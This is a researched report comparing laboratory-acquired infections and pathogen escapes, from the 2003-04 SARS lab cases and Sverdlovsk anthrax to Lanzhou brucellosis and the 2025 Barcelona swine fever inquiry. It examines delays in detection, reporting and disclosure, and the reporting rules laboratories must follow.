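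The panel could not determine how SARS virus got into the West Nile samples. The institute's records were so poor that nobody could establish whether live SARS virus was in the room on 23 August, although it had been there two days earlier. The panel also criticised the student's university supervisor for assuming that the host laboratory would look after his training and safety.

On 23 September, 15 days after the positive test, the Singapore Ministry of Health's *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (2003) summarised the findings and linked to the full report. The panel found no evidence that the student had infected anyone, but this conclusion was provisional. The panel had recommended further blood tests to rule out infections without symptoms, and the first were not due until 24 September. *Laboratory-Acquired Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, by Lim, Kurup and colleagues,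 later described the patient and the investigation in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

The institute stopped all level 3 work until it had carried out the panel's recommendations. The environment ministry, which was responsible for the institute, accepted the findings, called the incident "a good learning experience" and announced no penalties. DRASTIC reports that the environment minister apologised to the public at the end of September and said he bore more responsibility than the institute or the agency above it.

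### Taiwan: ten days between the spill and the hospital

The Taiwanese patient, by contrast, knew what he had handled. He was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in pathology who studied SARS at the Institute of Preventive Medical Research, a military biosafety level 4 laboratory outside Taipei. On 6 December 2003, while cleaning the laboratory alone, he found a torn waste bag leaking in a sealed transport cabinet.

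DRASTIC gives the most detailed account of what he did next. He seems to have thought that the bag had leaked for several days and that the virus was probably dead. He was also due to fly to Singapore the next day to talk about his research. The recommended method of decontaminating the cabinet, hydrogen peroxide vapour, takes hours, so he sprayed 70% alcohol instead and wiped up the liquid after ten minutes. The cabinet's built-in gloves did not reach the spot, so he opened the door and put his head inside, wearing an ordinary mask and surgical gloves but no protective gown.

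He flew to Singapore on 7 December with six colleagues and felt tired and sore the next day. His fever began on the night of 10 December, after he returned to Taipei. He told a clinic at the National Defence University, to which his institute belonged, that he had influenza, then stayed at home for six days while his father brought him food. He entered hospital on 16 December with a cough and signs of pneumonia, and doctors there readily suspected SARS. By 17 December laboratory tests had confirmed it, the institute had closed and the news was public.

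His father said in a television interview that his son had known early on that he might have SARS but feared the illness would bring shame on his laboratory and the country, and that he went to hospital only after the father threatened to kill himself. This is one relative's account, but it fits what the patient did. As a SARS researcher with a fever four days after a spill, he had an obvious reason to suspect SARS, but he gave the clinic a less alarming diagnosis.

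Fear was only part of the explanation, because the institute could have found out without his cooperation. Its university's clinic knew that he had a respiratory illness, and his superiors knew that he worked with SARS virus and was absent from work. WHO's investigators found that the institute had no medical monitoring programme and that senior managers could not say why nobody had followed him up. Dhawan and colleagues note that the institute also had no protocol for reporting incidents such as the spill. Its records did not show that he had been in the laboratory on the day of the spill, because he had lost his access card and borrowed somebody else's.

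Officials had trouble finding five foreigners who had sat near him on the flight home, but eventually located them in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the United States. Early reports gave 95 people in quarantine, while WHO's investigators counted 74. DRASTIC's breakdown of 19 people from his flights and 79 in Singapore adds up to 98, so none of these figures is very reliable. Nobody caught the disease from him. He had travelled before his fever began, and DRASTIC says he was not yet contagious.

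Su Ih-jen, the head of Taiwan's disease control agency, had told the press by 18 December that the man had been careless because he was in a hurry. In January 2004 a team of three WHO experts, again led by Della-Porta, investigated the case and visited five other laboratories, some of them still under construction. DRASTIC considers the official reporting generally open, apart from a few matters that the military setting obscured.

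The military suspended all its SARS research. Taiwan's Science Council ruled that the officer had broken the project's safety rules and barred him from applying for research funding. DRASTIC lists no penalty for the managers who had left him to work shifts of 12 to 14 hours, usually alone and without medical monitoring. A colleague who later had a spill could reasonably have concluded that the officer was right to worry about his career, even if he was wrong about the risk to his family.

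### Beijing: the nurse who gave the outbreak away

The Taiwanese case alarmed other governments that held SARS virus. On 18 December 2003 WHO issued new guidance on handling the virus, and China's Ministry of Health ordered tighter control of samples. The next day a senior ministry official, Qi Guoming, said on state television that an accident that caused an infection would be "a crime against the people and society". Ministry teams then inspected the country's 15 to 20 biosafety level 3 laboratories.

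The most prestigious of the laboratories was at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, part of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC). On 7 March 2004 a 26-year-old postgraduate student from Anhui province began an internship in the institute's viral diarrhoea department. She worked on other viruses and had no access to the level 3 laboratory. On 23 March she took a train home to Anhui, and two days later she had a fever. She returned to Beijing and was admitted to Jiangong Hospital with pneumonia on 29 March. Her mother came to look after her, and on 2 April they took a train back to Anhui.

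The intern never suspected SARS. Even after the outbreak became public, she told reporters that she had never entered a laboratory that stored the virus. It is unclear whether the doctors at Jiangong Hospital asked where she worked, or whether she told them.

Her employer knew that she was ill. DRASTIC, citing the Chinese magazine *Caijing*, reports that the institute did not find her symptoms suspicious and did not investigate further after her mother took her away. If that is right, the institute knew by about 2 April that an intern from a department where colleagues studied SARS had an unexplained pneumonia. The Ministry of Health later criticised the department because nobody had reported fevers among several staff, one of whom spent two weeks in hospital, even though the ministry's rules required it.

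The intern's infection came to light after a nurse fell ill, according to Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006) in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*. Liang was deputy head of Beijing's health bureau, so this is partly an official's account of his own department's work, but it is frank about the mistakes. The nurse, who was 20 and had looked after the intern at Jiangong Hospital, fell ill on 5 April. Her own hospital treated her for a lung infection, and on 8 April a panel of doctors thought she probably had tuberculosis. On 14 April she moved to Peking University People's Hospital, where staff took her history and found no contact with a SARS patient, because nobody had yet diagnosed the intern.

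The nurse's aunt and mother, who had been caring for her, developed fevers on 16 and 17 April. On 19 April the nurse's chest X-ray looked like SARS, and on 21 April her blood tested positive for antibodies to the virus. The hospital reported the result to the district disease control centre that day, and on 22 April the Ministry of Health informed WHO and the public. No binding rule required the ministry to tell WHO until the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations.

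In Anhui, the intern's mother fell ill on 8 April and died on 19 April, and the local health department then activated its SARS warning system. Doctors diagnosed the intern on 21 or 23 April (Liang and colleagues give both dates). In Beijing, they also identified a 31-year-old researcher from the intern's department, who had fallen ill on 17 April. He had had no close contact with the intern and had apparently caught the virus separately.

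Officials closed the institute on 23 April. They quarantined 747 contacts in Beijing and 115 in Anhui, though DRASTIC cites an unofficial total of nearly 1,000. The outbreak ended with nine cases and one death. The nine were the two researchers, the intern's mother, the nurse, three of the nurse's relatives, a retired doctor who had shared her hospital room and the doctor's daughter-in-law. Before anyone suspected SARS, seven hospitals had treated or assessed these patients in open wards. WHO's regional office praised the contact tracing as remarkably fast "once the alarm had been raised", but added that slow detection had allowed two further generations of infection.

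### Two infections that nobody had counted

The intern was not the first in her department to catch SARS. When officials tested the institute's staff in May 2004, they found antibodies to the virus in two more people. Both had had SARS-like illnesses in early February, on 8 February according to *Caijing*, and had gone to two other Beijing hospitals. Both recovered, and neither is known to have infected anyone.

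These illnesses began four weeks before the intern arrived. If somebody had tested the two workers for SARS in February, the department would probably have closed and she would not have started there. Whether the institute knew at the time that the workers had SARS is disputed. DRASTIC sees grounds to suspect a cover-up inside the institute. Dhawan and colleagues infer from both workers' hospital stays that the institute knew of their infections before the tests in May, but a hospital stay shows only that a person was ill, and the doctors who treated the two workers evidently did not diagnose SARS either. Still, the institute had even less excuse for missing these infections than the intern's, since both workers had been doing experiments on SARS virus.

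The probable cause was virus that the department believed to be dead. Staff treated it with a mixture of detergents in a level 3 laboratory, then took it to an ordinary laboratory for experiments. Nobody had checked that the method worked or tested each batch. All four infected workers came from the ordinary laboratory, and the dates of the experiments matched their likely incubation periods. Fluid from the mother's lungs also contained genetic material very similar to that of a strain the laboratory used.

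A panel of seven Chinese experts investigated, with support from WHO experts. According to DRASTIC, the panel formed on 12 May, three weeks after the nurse's positive test. Its members came from the Beijing disease control centre, the Academy of Military Medical Sciences and China CDC, so China CDC was helping to investigate its own institute.

The ministry published a status report on 1 July. It named the institute as the source and listed six failings, including the untested inactivation method, staff working alone in the level 3 laboratory and the unreported fevers. This was a considerable admission about a flagship institute, but it was incomplete. DRASTIC notes that the report described the two extra workers only as people with antibodies, omitted their illness in February and excluded them from its count of nine. The full text never became public, and Della-Porta, who had no part in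 this investigation, said he had hoped for "a full, more open account".

WHO's regional office responded with a statement, printed in Infection Control Today (2004), that WHO had not received all the detailed information, that nobody had yet thoroughly assessed practices at the institute and that other explanations for the outbreak remained possible. The statement also describes the February infections, including the month, so DRASTIC and Dhawan and colleagues are mistaken in writing that WHO first acknowledged them in October 2004. WHO evidently had that information by July and published it, although the ministry's report did not include it.

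Chinese journalists supplied most of the other missing details. *Caijing* disclosed the February infections on 21 May, 41 days before the ministry's report. *Southern Weekend* reported that the level 3 laboratory was so crowded that staff had moved the refrigerator with the SARS samples into a corridor. *Xinmin Weekly* wrote that ministry officials had inspected the institute in February and found problems, and that China CDC had not seriously carried out the improvements they asked for. DRASTIC wonders whether the two illnesses prompted that visit, but inspections were already under way across the country and nothing else supports the idea. All these articles relied partly on unnamed insiders.

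The penalties reached more senior officials than in Singapore or Taiwan. Li Liming, the director of China CDC, and one of his deputies resigned with official demerits. Li had told staff in May that they had no excuse. The institute's director, its deputy director and the head of the viral diarrhoea department received administrative sanctions. The ministry did not punish the student who had handled the badly inactivated virus, because it held that students were not directly responsible. DRASTIC calls the sanctions mostly symbolic, because several of the officials later held senior posts and the deputy director had his old title back by 2012. Li did lose his job, however, and no one in charge in the other two cases did.

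### The dates side by side

The February infections have their own column below, because including them in the April outbreak would hide the longest delay.

| | Singapore | Taiwan | Beijing, February | Beijing, April (the intern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 23 August 2003 | 6 December 2003 | Unknown | 7 to 22 March 2004 |
| First symptoms | 26 August | 8 December | 8 February 2004 | 25 March |
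| SARS identified | 8 September | 17 December | May, by blood test | 21 April, in the nurse |
| Public told of the case | 9 September | 17 December | 21 May, by a magazine | 22 April |
| Detection delay | 16 days | None for the spill | At least 83 days from first symptoms | 30 to 45 days |
| Notification delay | At most 1 day | 10 days from the spill | Unknown | Same day (district), 1 day (WHO) |
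| Publication delay | 1 day | 11 days from the spill | At most 20 days (magazine), 41 to 61 days (ministry) | 1 day |
| Official explanation | 23 September | By 18 December | 1 July, in part | 1 July |

The Taiwanese column depends heavily on what counts as detection. The officer saw the leak as it happened, so strictly the detection delay was zero and everything after it was a failure to notify. If detection meant a positive test, as it does for the other cases, Taiwan's delay would be 11 days, the shortest of all. A regulator who ranked laboratories by time to a confirmed diagnosis would therefore have wrongly favored Taiwan's over Singapore's, where the patient went to doctors almost at once and told them what he knew.

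All three governments told the public about their first positive test within about a day. China's health ministry was much slower to disclose the two February infections, which tests found in May but the ministry did not mention until 1 July. Most of the other delay came before any test, when the people who could have raised the alarm either did not recognize the infection or, in Taiwan, did not report it.

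### Why the delays differed

Hospitals detected SARS fastest when staff asked patients about their work. Beijing's case definition made that less likely. The definition, as Liang and colleagues describe it, required a suspected patient to have had contact with a SARS patient or to have travelled to an affected area in the previous 14 days. The intern had done neither. The definition did not cover laboratory work, although by the spring of 2004 a laboratory was one of the most likely places to catch the disease. The surveillance system missed her when Jiangong Hospital admitted her on 29 March, even though hospitals across China made daily SARS reports until 1 April.

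The nurse's infection was found because her relatives fell ill too. A hospital that relies on clusters of cases finds a laboratory infection only after it has spread, and may never find one that stops with the worker. The two February patients infected nobody, and their infections went undetected until someone tested the whole staff. Similar infections may have occurred elsewhere, since nobody routinely tested laboratory workers who had recovered from a fever.

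An employer that monitored its staff's health could have acted sooner than a hospital, because it would have known which infections its staff might have caught. The laboratories in Singapore and Taiwan had no health monitoring system. The Beijing institute was subject to rules on health monitoring and accident reporting but ignored them, so written rules alone were not enough. After the outbreak, WHO's regional office recommended occupational health services for laboratory workers and told doctors to take a detailed occupational history.

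Taiwan is the only case with good evidence that fear of blame delayed reporting. The delay was probably about six days, from the infected researcher's fever until he went to the hospital, and perhaps also the four days before the fever, if he would otherwise have reported the spill. The patients in Singapore and Beijing did not know they had anything to report. Qi's talk of a crime could have discouraged managers in Beijing from investigating the February fevers, but there is no testimony that it did.

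Outside investigators had little effect on how quickly the public heard of a case, but they greatly increased how much it learned about the cause. In Singapore, foreign experts questioned the staff themselves, and the ministry published their full findings within 15 days. In Beijing, the official account came out 71 days after the nurse's positive test, while WHO's experts were still asking for details. The comparison is a little unfair to China, which had to stop an outbreak before it could concentrate on the cause. But WHO declared the outbreak contained on 18 May, and the Chinese ministry was still withholding the full report in July.

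The state ran all three laboratories, so state control alone cannot explain the contrast. The investigators answered to the laboratory's owner only in Beijing. Singapore's institute belonged to the environment ministry, and the health ministry appointed the panel that criticised it. Taiwan's belonged to the military, but the civilian disease control agency spoke to the press about the accident and WHO sent its own team. In Beijing, the Ministry of Health supervised China CDC, appointed the investigators, decided the penalties and controlled what WHO saw. Unlike the Soviet authorities, who had denied the military source of the Sverdlovsk anthrax, the ministry did not deny that the virus came from its own institute. But it had little reason to publicise a February inspection that had found problems and failed to get them fixed.

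## Which laboratory escapes were concealed, and how did they come out?

China's health ministry left two infections out of its account of the Beijing outbreak, but it named its own institute as the source. Other operators have said nothing, and the Soviet government gave a false explanation of an anthrax epidemic and kept to it for more than a decade. In those cases, people with no duty to report revealed the facts, using evidence the operator had failed to control, such as gravestones, e-mails and blood samples. In a few other cases, outsiders suspect a laboratory but cannot prove it.

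### Sverdlovsk: graves, sheep and one day's wind

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals. People can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in its spores, but not from one another. The city had a military microbiology facility, Compound 19, whose officials later said they had been developing a vaccine.

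Local doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, describe a large public health response. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, and clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 adults considered eligible. Newspapers and posters warned people about uninspected meat and sick animals, and officials burned meat at checkpoints on the roads from the south. The false explanation that meat was the source may have cost lives. Treating households made sense if people had caught anthrax from meat, but if it was airborne, the people who worked beside the patients needed antibiotics too. New patients kept falling ill until the middle of May.

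Reports of a military accident reached the Western press early in 1980. Later that year, Soviet journals published articles blaming contaminated meat. In 1988 two Soviet doctors told audiences in the United States that there had been 96 patients, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with anthrax of the skin, and that all 64 deaths were in the intestinal group. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had pressed for an independent visit, heard them with three of his later co-authors. All four found the doctors' case plausible but wanted more evidence.

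The KGB confiscated the hospital and public health records from the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, but pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies and preserved some of the tissue. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* reports that the bodies consistently had bleeding and dead tissue in the lymph nodes of the chest, where inhaled anthrax does its damage. Only nine had inflamed lymph nodes around the gut, where eaten anthrax would be expected to cause damage.

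The official admission came in May 1992, when the press quoted Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. He gave no details. The chairman of a disarmament committee created by Yeltsin then said he doubted the admission.

Meselson's team reached the city that June and returned in August 1993. They started from a list of 68 dead, which the government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families, and compared it with the gravestones in a part of the cemetery reserved for anthrax victims. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, as well as nine survivors or their families. Their final table listed 77 patients, of whom 66 died and 11 survived.

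Next the team worked out where each patient had been during the day. Five men who lived and worked elsewhere had all attended reserve training at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, as one family's diary confirmed, and the men went home every evening, so if they breathed in the spores at the base, they did so in the daytime that week. The team then placed workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home. It had enough information to place 66 patients, by coincidence the same number as had died. Of these, 57 were in a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked outside it. The remaining six included a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker, whose jobs could have taken them there.

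Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages south of the city, all on the line of the strip if it is extended into the countryside. The farthest, Abramovo, is 50 km from Compound 19. Weather records from the city's airport showed that between the start of the reservists' classes and the first recorded illness, on 4 April, the wind blew along that line only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of April, fewer than 2% of the reports recorded wind from that direction.

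Infected meat could not have produced this pattern. Meat reaches family kitchens through shops and markets, so it would have infected households scattered across the city, regardless of where the victims worked. But 18 employees fell ill at one ceramics factory in the strip, ten of them in a single large building. Animals would also have had to fall sick before people did, yet the earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis were on 5 April, a day after the first human case. Some papers mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another that died on 3 April, but without a documented diagnosis. In Abramovo, where the sheep died, residents told the team that nobody had caught anthrax. It remains unexplained why none of the 77 patients was a child, but infected meat would not explain that either.

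Meselson called the result "definitive proof", according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). It is very strong evidence of where and when the spores escaped, but it does not show how. The usual explanation, that workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it, comes largely from Ken Alibek, a former senior Soviet scientist. Dhawan and colleagues repeat this account, in which senior officers learned of the accident but did not inform the city. They also date the escape to 3 or 4 April, which is hard to reconcile with the wind records. Researchers later recovered the genome of the anthrax strain from the pathologists' specimens, as Infection Control Today reported.

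### Texas A&M: a request for e-mails

In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University leaned into an aerosol chamber to clean it and became seriously ill with brucellosis. The university had not obtained approval for her to work with the bacterium, according to the Sun Journal. Federal rules required the university to report the infection as soon as it knew and to file a form within seven days, as Scoop explains, but it did neither. CDC inspectors visited the laboratory in 2006 while she was at home sick, and nobody told them about her, according to Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny*. The evidence was in the university's own files, which outsiders could request under the state's public information law.

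The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin that monitored research on biological weapons agents, uncovered the infection at Texas A&M University. Its director, Edward Hammond, had been requesting records since October 2006, and on 10 April 2007 the university released e-mails about the infection. The university notified CDC that month, a year after doctors had confirmed the illness, according to CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. Documents that followed on 25 June showed that three other workers had tested positive on 3 April 2006 for Q fever, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock, and that the university had not reported these cases either. The Sunshine Project made the cases public in a press release that Fierce Biotech's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again* reproduces.

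Once CDC knew, it ordered the university on 30 June 2007 to stop all work on select agents, the US term for microbes and toxins under special federal control. A spokesman said that it had never given a laboratory such a broad order. In September it published a long list of violations, including infections and exposures that the university had reported late or not at all. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, which CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) describes as the largest fine of its kind. The maximum would have been over $6 million, since the rules allowed $500,000 per violation and the government counted more than a dozen. The university's president had proposed the $1 million herself to restart the research sooner.

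The fine was small for a university that spent $570 million a year on research, and the suspension, by then almost eight months old, probably hurt more. Hammond thought the publicity did the most harm. If he was right, the university had a strong motive to keep quiet, and its silence would have worked if he had not requested its records. Unlike the vague promise Bedson gave in Birmingham, the duty to report was clear and had a deadline, but the regulator had no way to notice a missing report. Records requests work only if somebody suspects there is something to find and the university has written it down, and a private company would normally not have had to answer one at all.

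### Lanzhou: the more people the city tested, the more it found

Between 24 July and 20 August 2019, a state-owned factory in Lanzhou that made a brucellosis vaccine for animals used expired disinfectant, so its exhaust carried live bacteria over the city. Yicai Global's *China's Lanzhou Reports Over 3,200 Brucellosis Cases Due to Vaccine Lab Fumes* gives these dates from the authorities' investigation. Nobody seems to have noticed the leak until November, when blood tests came back positive for students at the Lanzhou Veterinary Research Institute, which was downwind of the factory. BusinessLIVE's *Brucellosis outbreak infects thousands in China* (2020) reports that another 13 people, in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang, also tested positive after working at the institute that August.

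The public learned of the outbreak quickly, but its size took much longer to emerge. The factory closed on 7 December 2019, and by the end of that month the provincial health authority had counted 181 infections at the institute. The factory lost its licence to make the vaccine in January. NTD's *Bacterial Outbreak Infects Thousands After Factory Leak in China* reports that it apologised publicly in February and said it had punished eight people. On 15 September 2020, almost 13 months after the leak ended, the city's health commission announced 3,245 cases. By the end of November the count had more than tripled, to over 50 times what the government had acknowledged the previous December, according to Caixin's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020).

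| Count as of | People infected | People tested | Share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2019 (institute only) | 181 | Not stated | |
| 14 September 2020 | 3,245 | More than 21,800 | 15% |
| 5 November 2020 | 6,620 | 55,725 | 12% |
| 30 November 2020 | 10,528 | 68,571 | 15% |

The share of positive tests hardly changed, so the count grew mainly because the city tested more people. These figures do not support Dhawan and colleagues' claim that transmission continued for at least 12 months, since most of the later positives could date from the original leak. The city may also have drawn the affected area too narrowly. In early November, China Daily's *6,620 brucella cases confirmed in NW China, compensation allocated* (2020) reported that tests had covered 97.5% of the population concerned, yet by the end of the month the city had tested nearly 13,000 more people and found almost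 4,000 more infections.

It is unclear whether officials in December 2019 hid the scale of the outbreak or had not investigated it. They did not deny the leak or blame another source. But the wind that carried the infection to the institute also blew over the surrounding streets, and anyone who knew that had a reason to test residents that winter. Antibiotics usually cure the disease, but some symptoms can return or persist, so residents who learned of their infection a year late had lost time for treatment.

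On the scale used for the other cases, the delays look like this:

| | Sverdlovsk | Texas A&M, *Brucella* | Texas A&M, Q fever | Lanzhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 2 April 1979 | February 2006 | Unknown | From 24 July 2019 |
| First noticed | 11 April, by doctors | April 2006 | 3 April 2006 | November 2019 |
| Detection delay | 9 days | About 2 months | Unknown | 100 to 129 days |
| Notification delay | The military is not known to have told the city | About 12 months | More than 14 months | At most 36 days (factory shut) |
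| Publication delay | 13 years, for the source | About 12 months | Almost 15 months | At most 60 days for the first count, 290 to 319 days for the September count |

If Alibek's account is right, the Sverdlovsk column makes the military look better than it should, because officers at Compound 19 knew of the accident before any patient fell ill and the detection delay was close to zero.

### The influenza virus of 1977

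In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in north-eastern China, then in the Soviet Union and soon worldwide. H1N1 had disappeared from people two decades earlier, when the pandemic strain of 1957 replaced it. The new epidemic was mild, and it mainly struck people under 21 because older people still had some immunity from when H1N1 last circulated.

The 1977 influenza virus was genetically close to strains from 1949 and 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they pass between people, so a strain that had been spreading unseen since the 1950s should have changed a great deal. The simplest explanation is that it had been frozen in the intervening years. Many of the samples were also sensitive to temperature, a property that researchers select for when they develop weakened live vaccines. Dhawan and colleagues suggest that a Chinese or Soviet vaccine facility thawed an old strain after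 a 1976 outbreak of swine influenza at a US army base revived interest in vaccination.

Virologists in China and the Soviet Union rejected the idea of an accident, and Western scientists mostly avoided the subject because they wanted to keep working with their Chinese and Soviet colleagues during the Cold War. Others proposed that the virus had lain dormant in an animal. In 2006 a paper reported finding such a virus in meltwater from Siberian lakes, where migrating birds might have left it, but two years later another researcher showed that the meltwater strain had come from a laboratory. By about 2010 most specialists had accepted a laboratory source.

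Dhawan and colleagues go further and list the epidemic among confirmed laboratory outbreaks, which is too strong a claim. The genetic evidence that people had stored the virus is very good, but nobody has identified the laboratory. The virus might have escaped by accident or spread from volunteers in a vaccine trial, and researchers cannot tell which from the genome. Without records from the institutes concerned, the question will probably remain unresolved.

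### The Wuhan records

The same lack of records has held up the inquiry into the origins of SARS-CoV-2. WHO assigned it to a panel of 27 independent experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, which published its findings on 27 June 2025. In 2022 the group had recommended interviewing staff at laboratories in and around Wuhan, where the first known cases occurred, and reviewing the laboratories' inventories, safety records and staff sickness during 2019. WHO then asked the Chinese government for such records from the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the city's disease control centre.

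China refused to let investigators examine its laboratories and proposed that they examine laboratories in other countries instead, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). WHO's advisory group had only verbal assurances from representatives of the Wuhan Institute of Virology that staff followed the proper procedures, and the international team that visited in 2021 had not physically inspected the institute. The group concluded that it could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident.

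The group found that most available published evidence supports an animal origin, in which the virus passed to people from bats or through another species. The Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold wild animals, played a significant part in the early spread. But the closest known bat viruses are too distantly related to be the direct source, and nobody has found an intermediate animal. WHO (2025) said that China has not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or detailed information about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets. The United States also did not give WHO the data behind its intelligence assessments, and Germany said that its own report was still in preparation.

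A government with nothing to hide might also resent an inspection, and complete health records could clear a laboratory as well as incriminate it, so the refusal is not evidence of an accident. The group disagreed about how much attention the laboratory hypothesis deserved. One author objected to including it at all, one member resigned, and three others, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be listed as authors. *COVID's origins*, a later article in *Nature* by 23 of the original 27 members, repeated that most of the evidence favours an animal source and that the origin cannot be certain without the missing information.

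### Barcelona: an inquiry in public

Spain has handled a suspected laboratory escape more openly than China has. On 25 and 26 November 2025, two dead wild boar turned up a few hundred metres from the Animal Health Research Centre (CReSA), a Catalan government laboratory at Bellaterra, near Barcelona. They had died of African swine fever, a viral disease that kills pigs and boar but does not infect people. Spain had not had a case since 1994.

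The laboratory had been testing a vaccine on 15 pigs that autumn, using a weakened virus derived from the strain that started the current European epidemic in Georgia. On 6 November a storm caused floods and power cuts, and the laboratory's carcass digester, which turns infected bodies into sterile waste, failed. On 5 December, only ten days after the first dead boar, Spain's agriculture ministry said publicly that the virus might have escaped from the laboratory. When El País asked in January what had gone wrong with the digester, a laboratory spokeswoman replied that this was "private information" (*El enigma del brote de peste porcina africana en Barcelona*, 2026).

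In a preliminary report in February 2026, the ministry's scientific committee said it had compared the boar virus with 81 samples from the laboratory and found no match. The virus belonged to a genetic group that nobody had described before and lacked a stretch of DNA containing at least 21 genes, as infoLibre's *El virus de la peste porcina africana no se ‘escapó’ del laboratorio* explains. A separate genetic study for the Catalan government had reached the same result in December. The committee thought contaminated food, perhaps a discarded sandwich, would fit well with an outbreak that appeared in isolation.

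The committee's report called any firm conclusion premature and declined to weigh the possibilities against each other while the official and judicial inquiries were under way, according to Diari de Sabadell's *La teoria de l'entrepà contaminat torna a guanyar força*. The title of infoLibre's article, which says that the virus did not escape from the laboratory, therefore goes further than the committee did. The genetic comparison also depended on an inventory supplied by the laboratory, so it could not have detected a virus missing from the list. The age of the oldest boar carcasses suggests that the outbreak began before the digester failed, which makes the digester an unlikely cause but does not rule out an earlier escape.

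On 1 July 2026, police seized samples and data from the laboratory for the second time, on a judge's orders, as Libertad Digital's *Nuevo registro en el laboratorio de la Generalidad para aclarar el origen* (2026) reports. They also went to a molecular biology centre of Spain's national research council, according to Redacción Médica's *Nuevo registro en el laboratorio sospechoso de la fuga de peste porcina* (2026). The inquiry has not ended. At the end of November 2026, Interempresas' *Un año de dudas y pérdidas de 1.000 millones de euros* listed four explanations still open: a laboratory accident, natural spread from elsewhere in Europe, a deliberate release and accidental transport by people. By then there had been 86 outbreak sites and almost 460 infected boar but no infected farm, and a farmers' union put Spain's losses at €1,044 million.

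Spain had a lot of export income at risk, but animal disease rules made it difficult to keep quiet. Governments must notify the World Organisation for Animal Health within 24 hours of confirming an outbreak, and a late report can bring trade bans. Disclosure was probably also easier because the ministry in Madrid, unlike China's health ministry in 2004, was not responsible for the laboratory it suspected.

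### Signs that outsiders can see

Dhawan and colleagues counted 70 reported laboratory leaks since 1901 and studied seven well-documented outbreaks in detail to look for features that might alert investigators to an undeclared leak. They sorted these features into seven groups, and the cases above include an example of each.

| Sign | Example |
|---|---|
| Unusual strain | The 1977 influenza virus resembled strains from 1949 and 1950 |
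| Unusual symptoms or victims | The Sverdlovsk victims had anthrax in the chest |
| Unusual location | Most of the Sverdlovsk victims were in a strip that began at Compound 19 |
| Unusual spread | The 1977 influenza spread through a Chinese province in summer |
| Late official action or communication | Lanzhou announced thousands of cases ten months after the first positive tests |
| False information | Soviet officials blamed meat |
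| Earlier safety problems | Workers at Compound 19 had complained about clogged filters |

Animals can also give an early warning. In Sverdlovsk sheep were dying in the villages several days before the doctors confirmed anthrax in people.

The list is useful for deciding where to look, and Dhawan and colleagues offer it for that purpose, not as a test of origin. They had already attributed all seven outbreaks to laboratories, so their study cannot show how often natural outbreaks have the same features. Governments are often late and misleading about natural epidemics too. The number of signs also doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. The SARS infections of 2003 and 2004 had the fewest signs, 13, although their laboratory origin is beyond serious doubt. A 1955 polio vaccine that contained live virus had the most, 19, although most people would call that a manufacturing fault and not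 an escape.

Genetic evidence can also mislead. In 1995 Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a virus that mosquitoes carry between horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia. The virus was almost identical to one isolated in 1963 that local laboratories still used in diagnostic tests, and many investigators concluded that it had escaped from one of them. Between 2000 and 2003 the same strain, hardly changed, caused further outbreaks in Venezuela, far from any laboratory that worked with it. If the virus can stay nearly unchanged in nature, its resemblance to an old sample is much weaker evidence of an escape, and some of the investigators reconsidered. Such a resemblance is stronger evidence for influenza, which changes every year. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* advises investigators not to treat genetic data alone as proof of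 a laboratory release, and to watch for disease clusters near high-containment laboratories and unexplained illness among their staff.

Illness among staff is probably the most direct sign of an escape, and the hardest for an outsider to see. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes laboratories where routine blood tests showed that workers had been infected at some point, although nobody knew of any accident. The two February infections in Beijing were discovered the same way. Only an employer or a government can order such tests, so anyone else has to ask them for the results.

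## What must laboratories report today, and how much goes unreported?

A laboratory can usually keep its staff's blood tests and accident records to itself until someone asks for them, but it must report certain accidents to an official without being asked. The United States, Canada and Britain each define those accidents differently.

| Rules | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
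|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US select agent rules (42 CFR 73.19 and APHIS/CDC Form 3) | Anyone holding a select agent, including a hospital laboratory that finds one in a sample | Theft, loss or release, including a worker's exposure | Immediately on discovery, with a full form within 7 calendar days | CDC or the Agriculture Department | Yearly totals without names |
| NIH Guidelines (US) | Institutions that take NIH money for genetic engineering research | Significant accidents, illnesses and violations in that research | 30 days, or immediately for certain exposures | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Minutes of the local biosafety committee |
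| Human Pathogens and Toxins Act (Canada) | Licence holder, whose staff must first tell it | Reasonable suspicion of an accidental release, an illness or a missing microbe | Without delay | Minister of Health, through the Public Health Agency | Yearly statistics without names |
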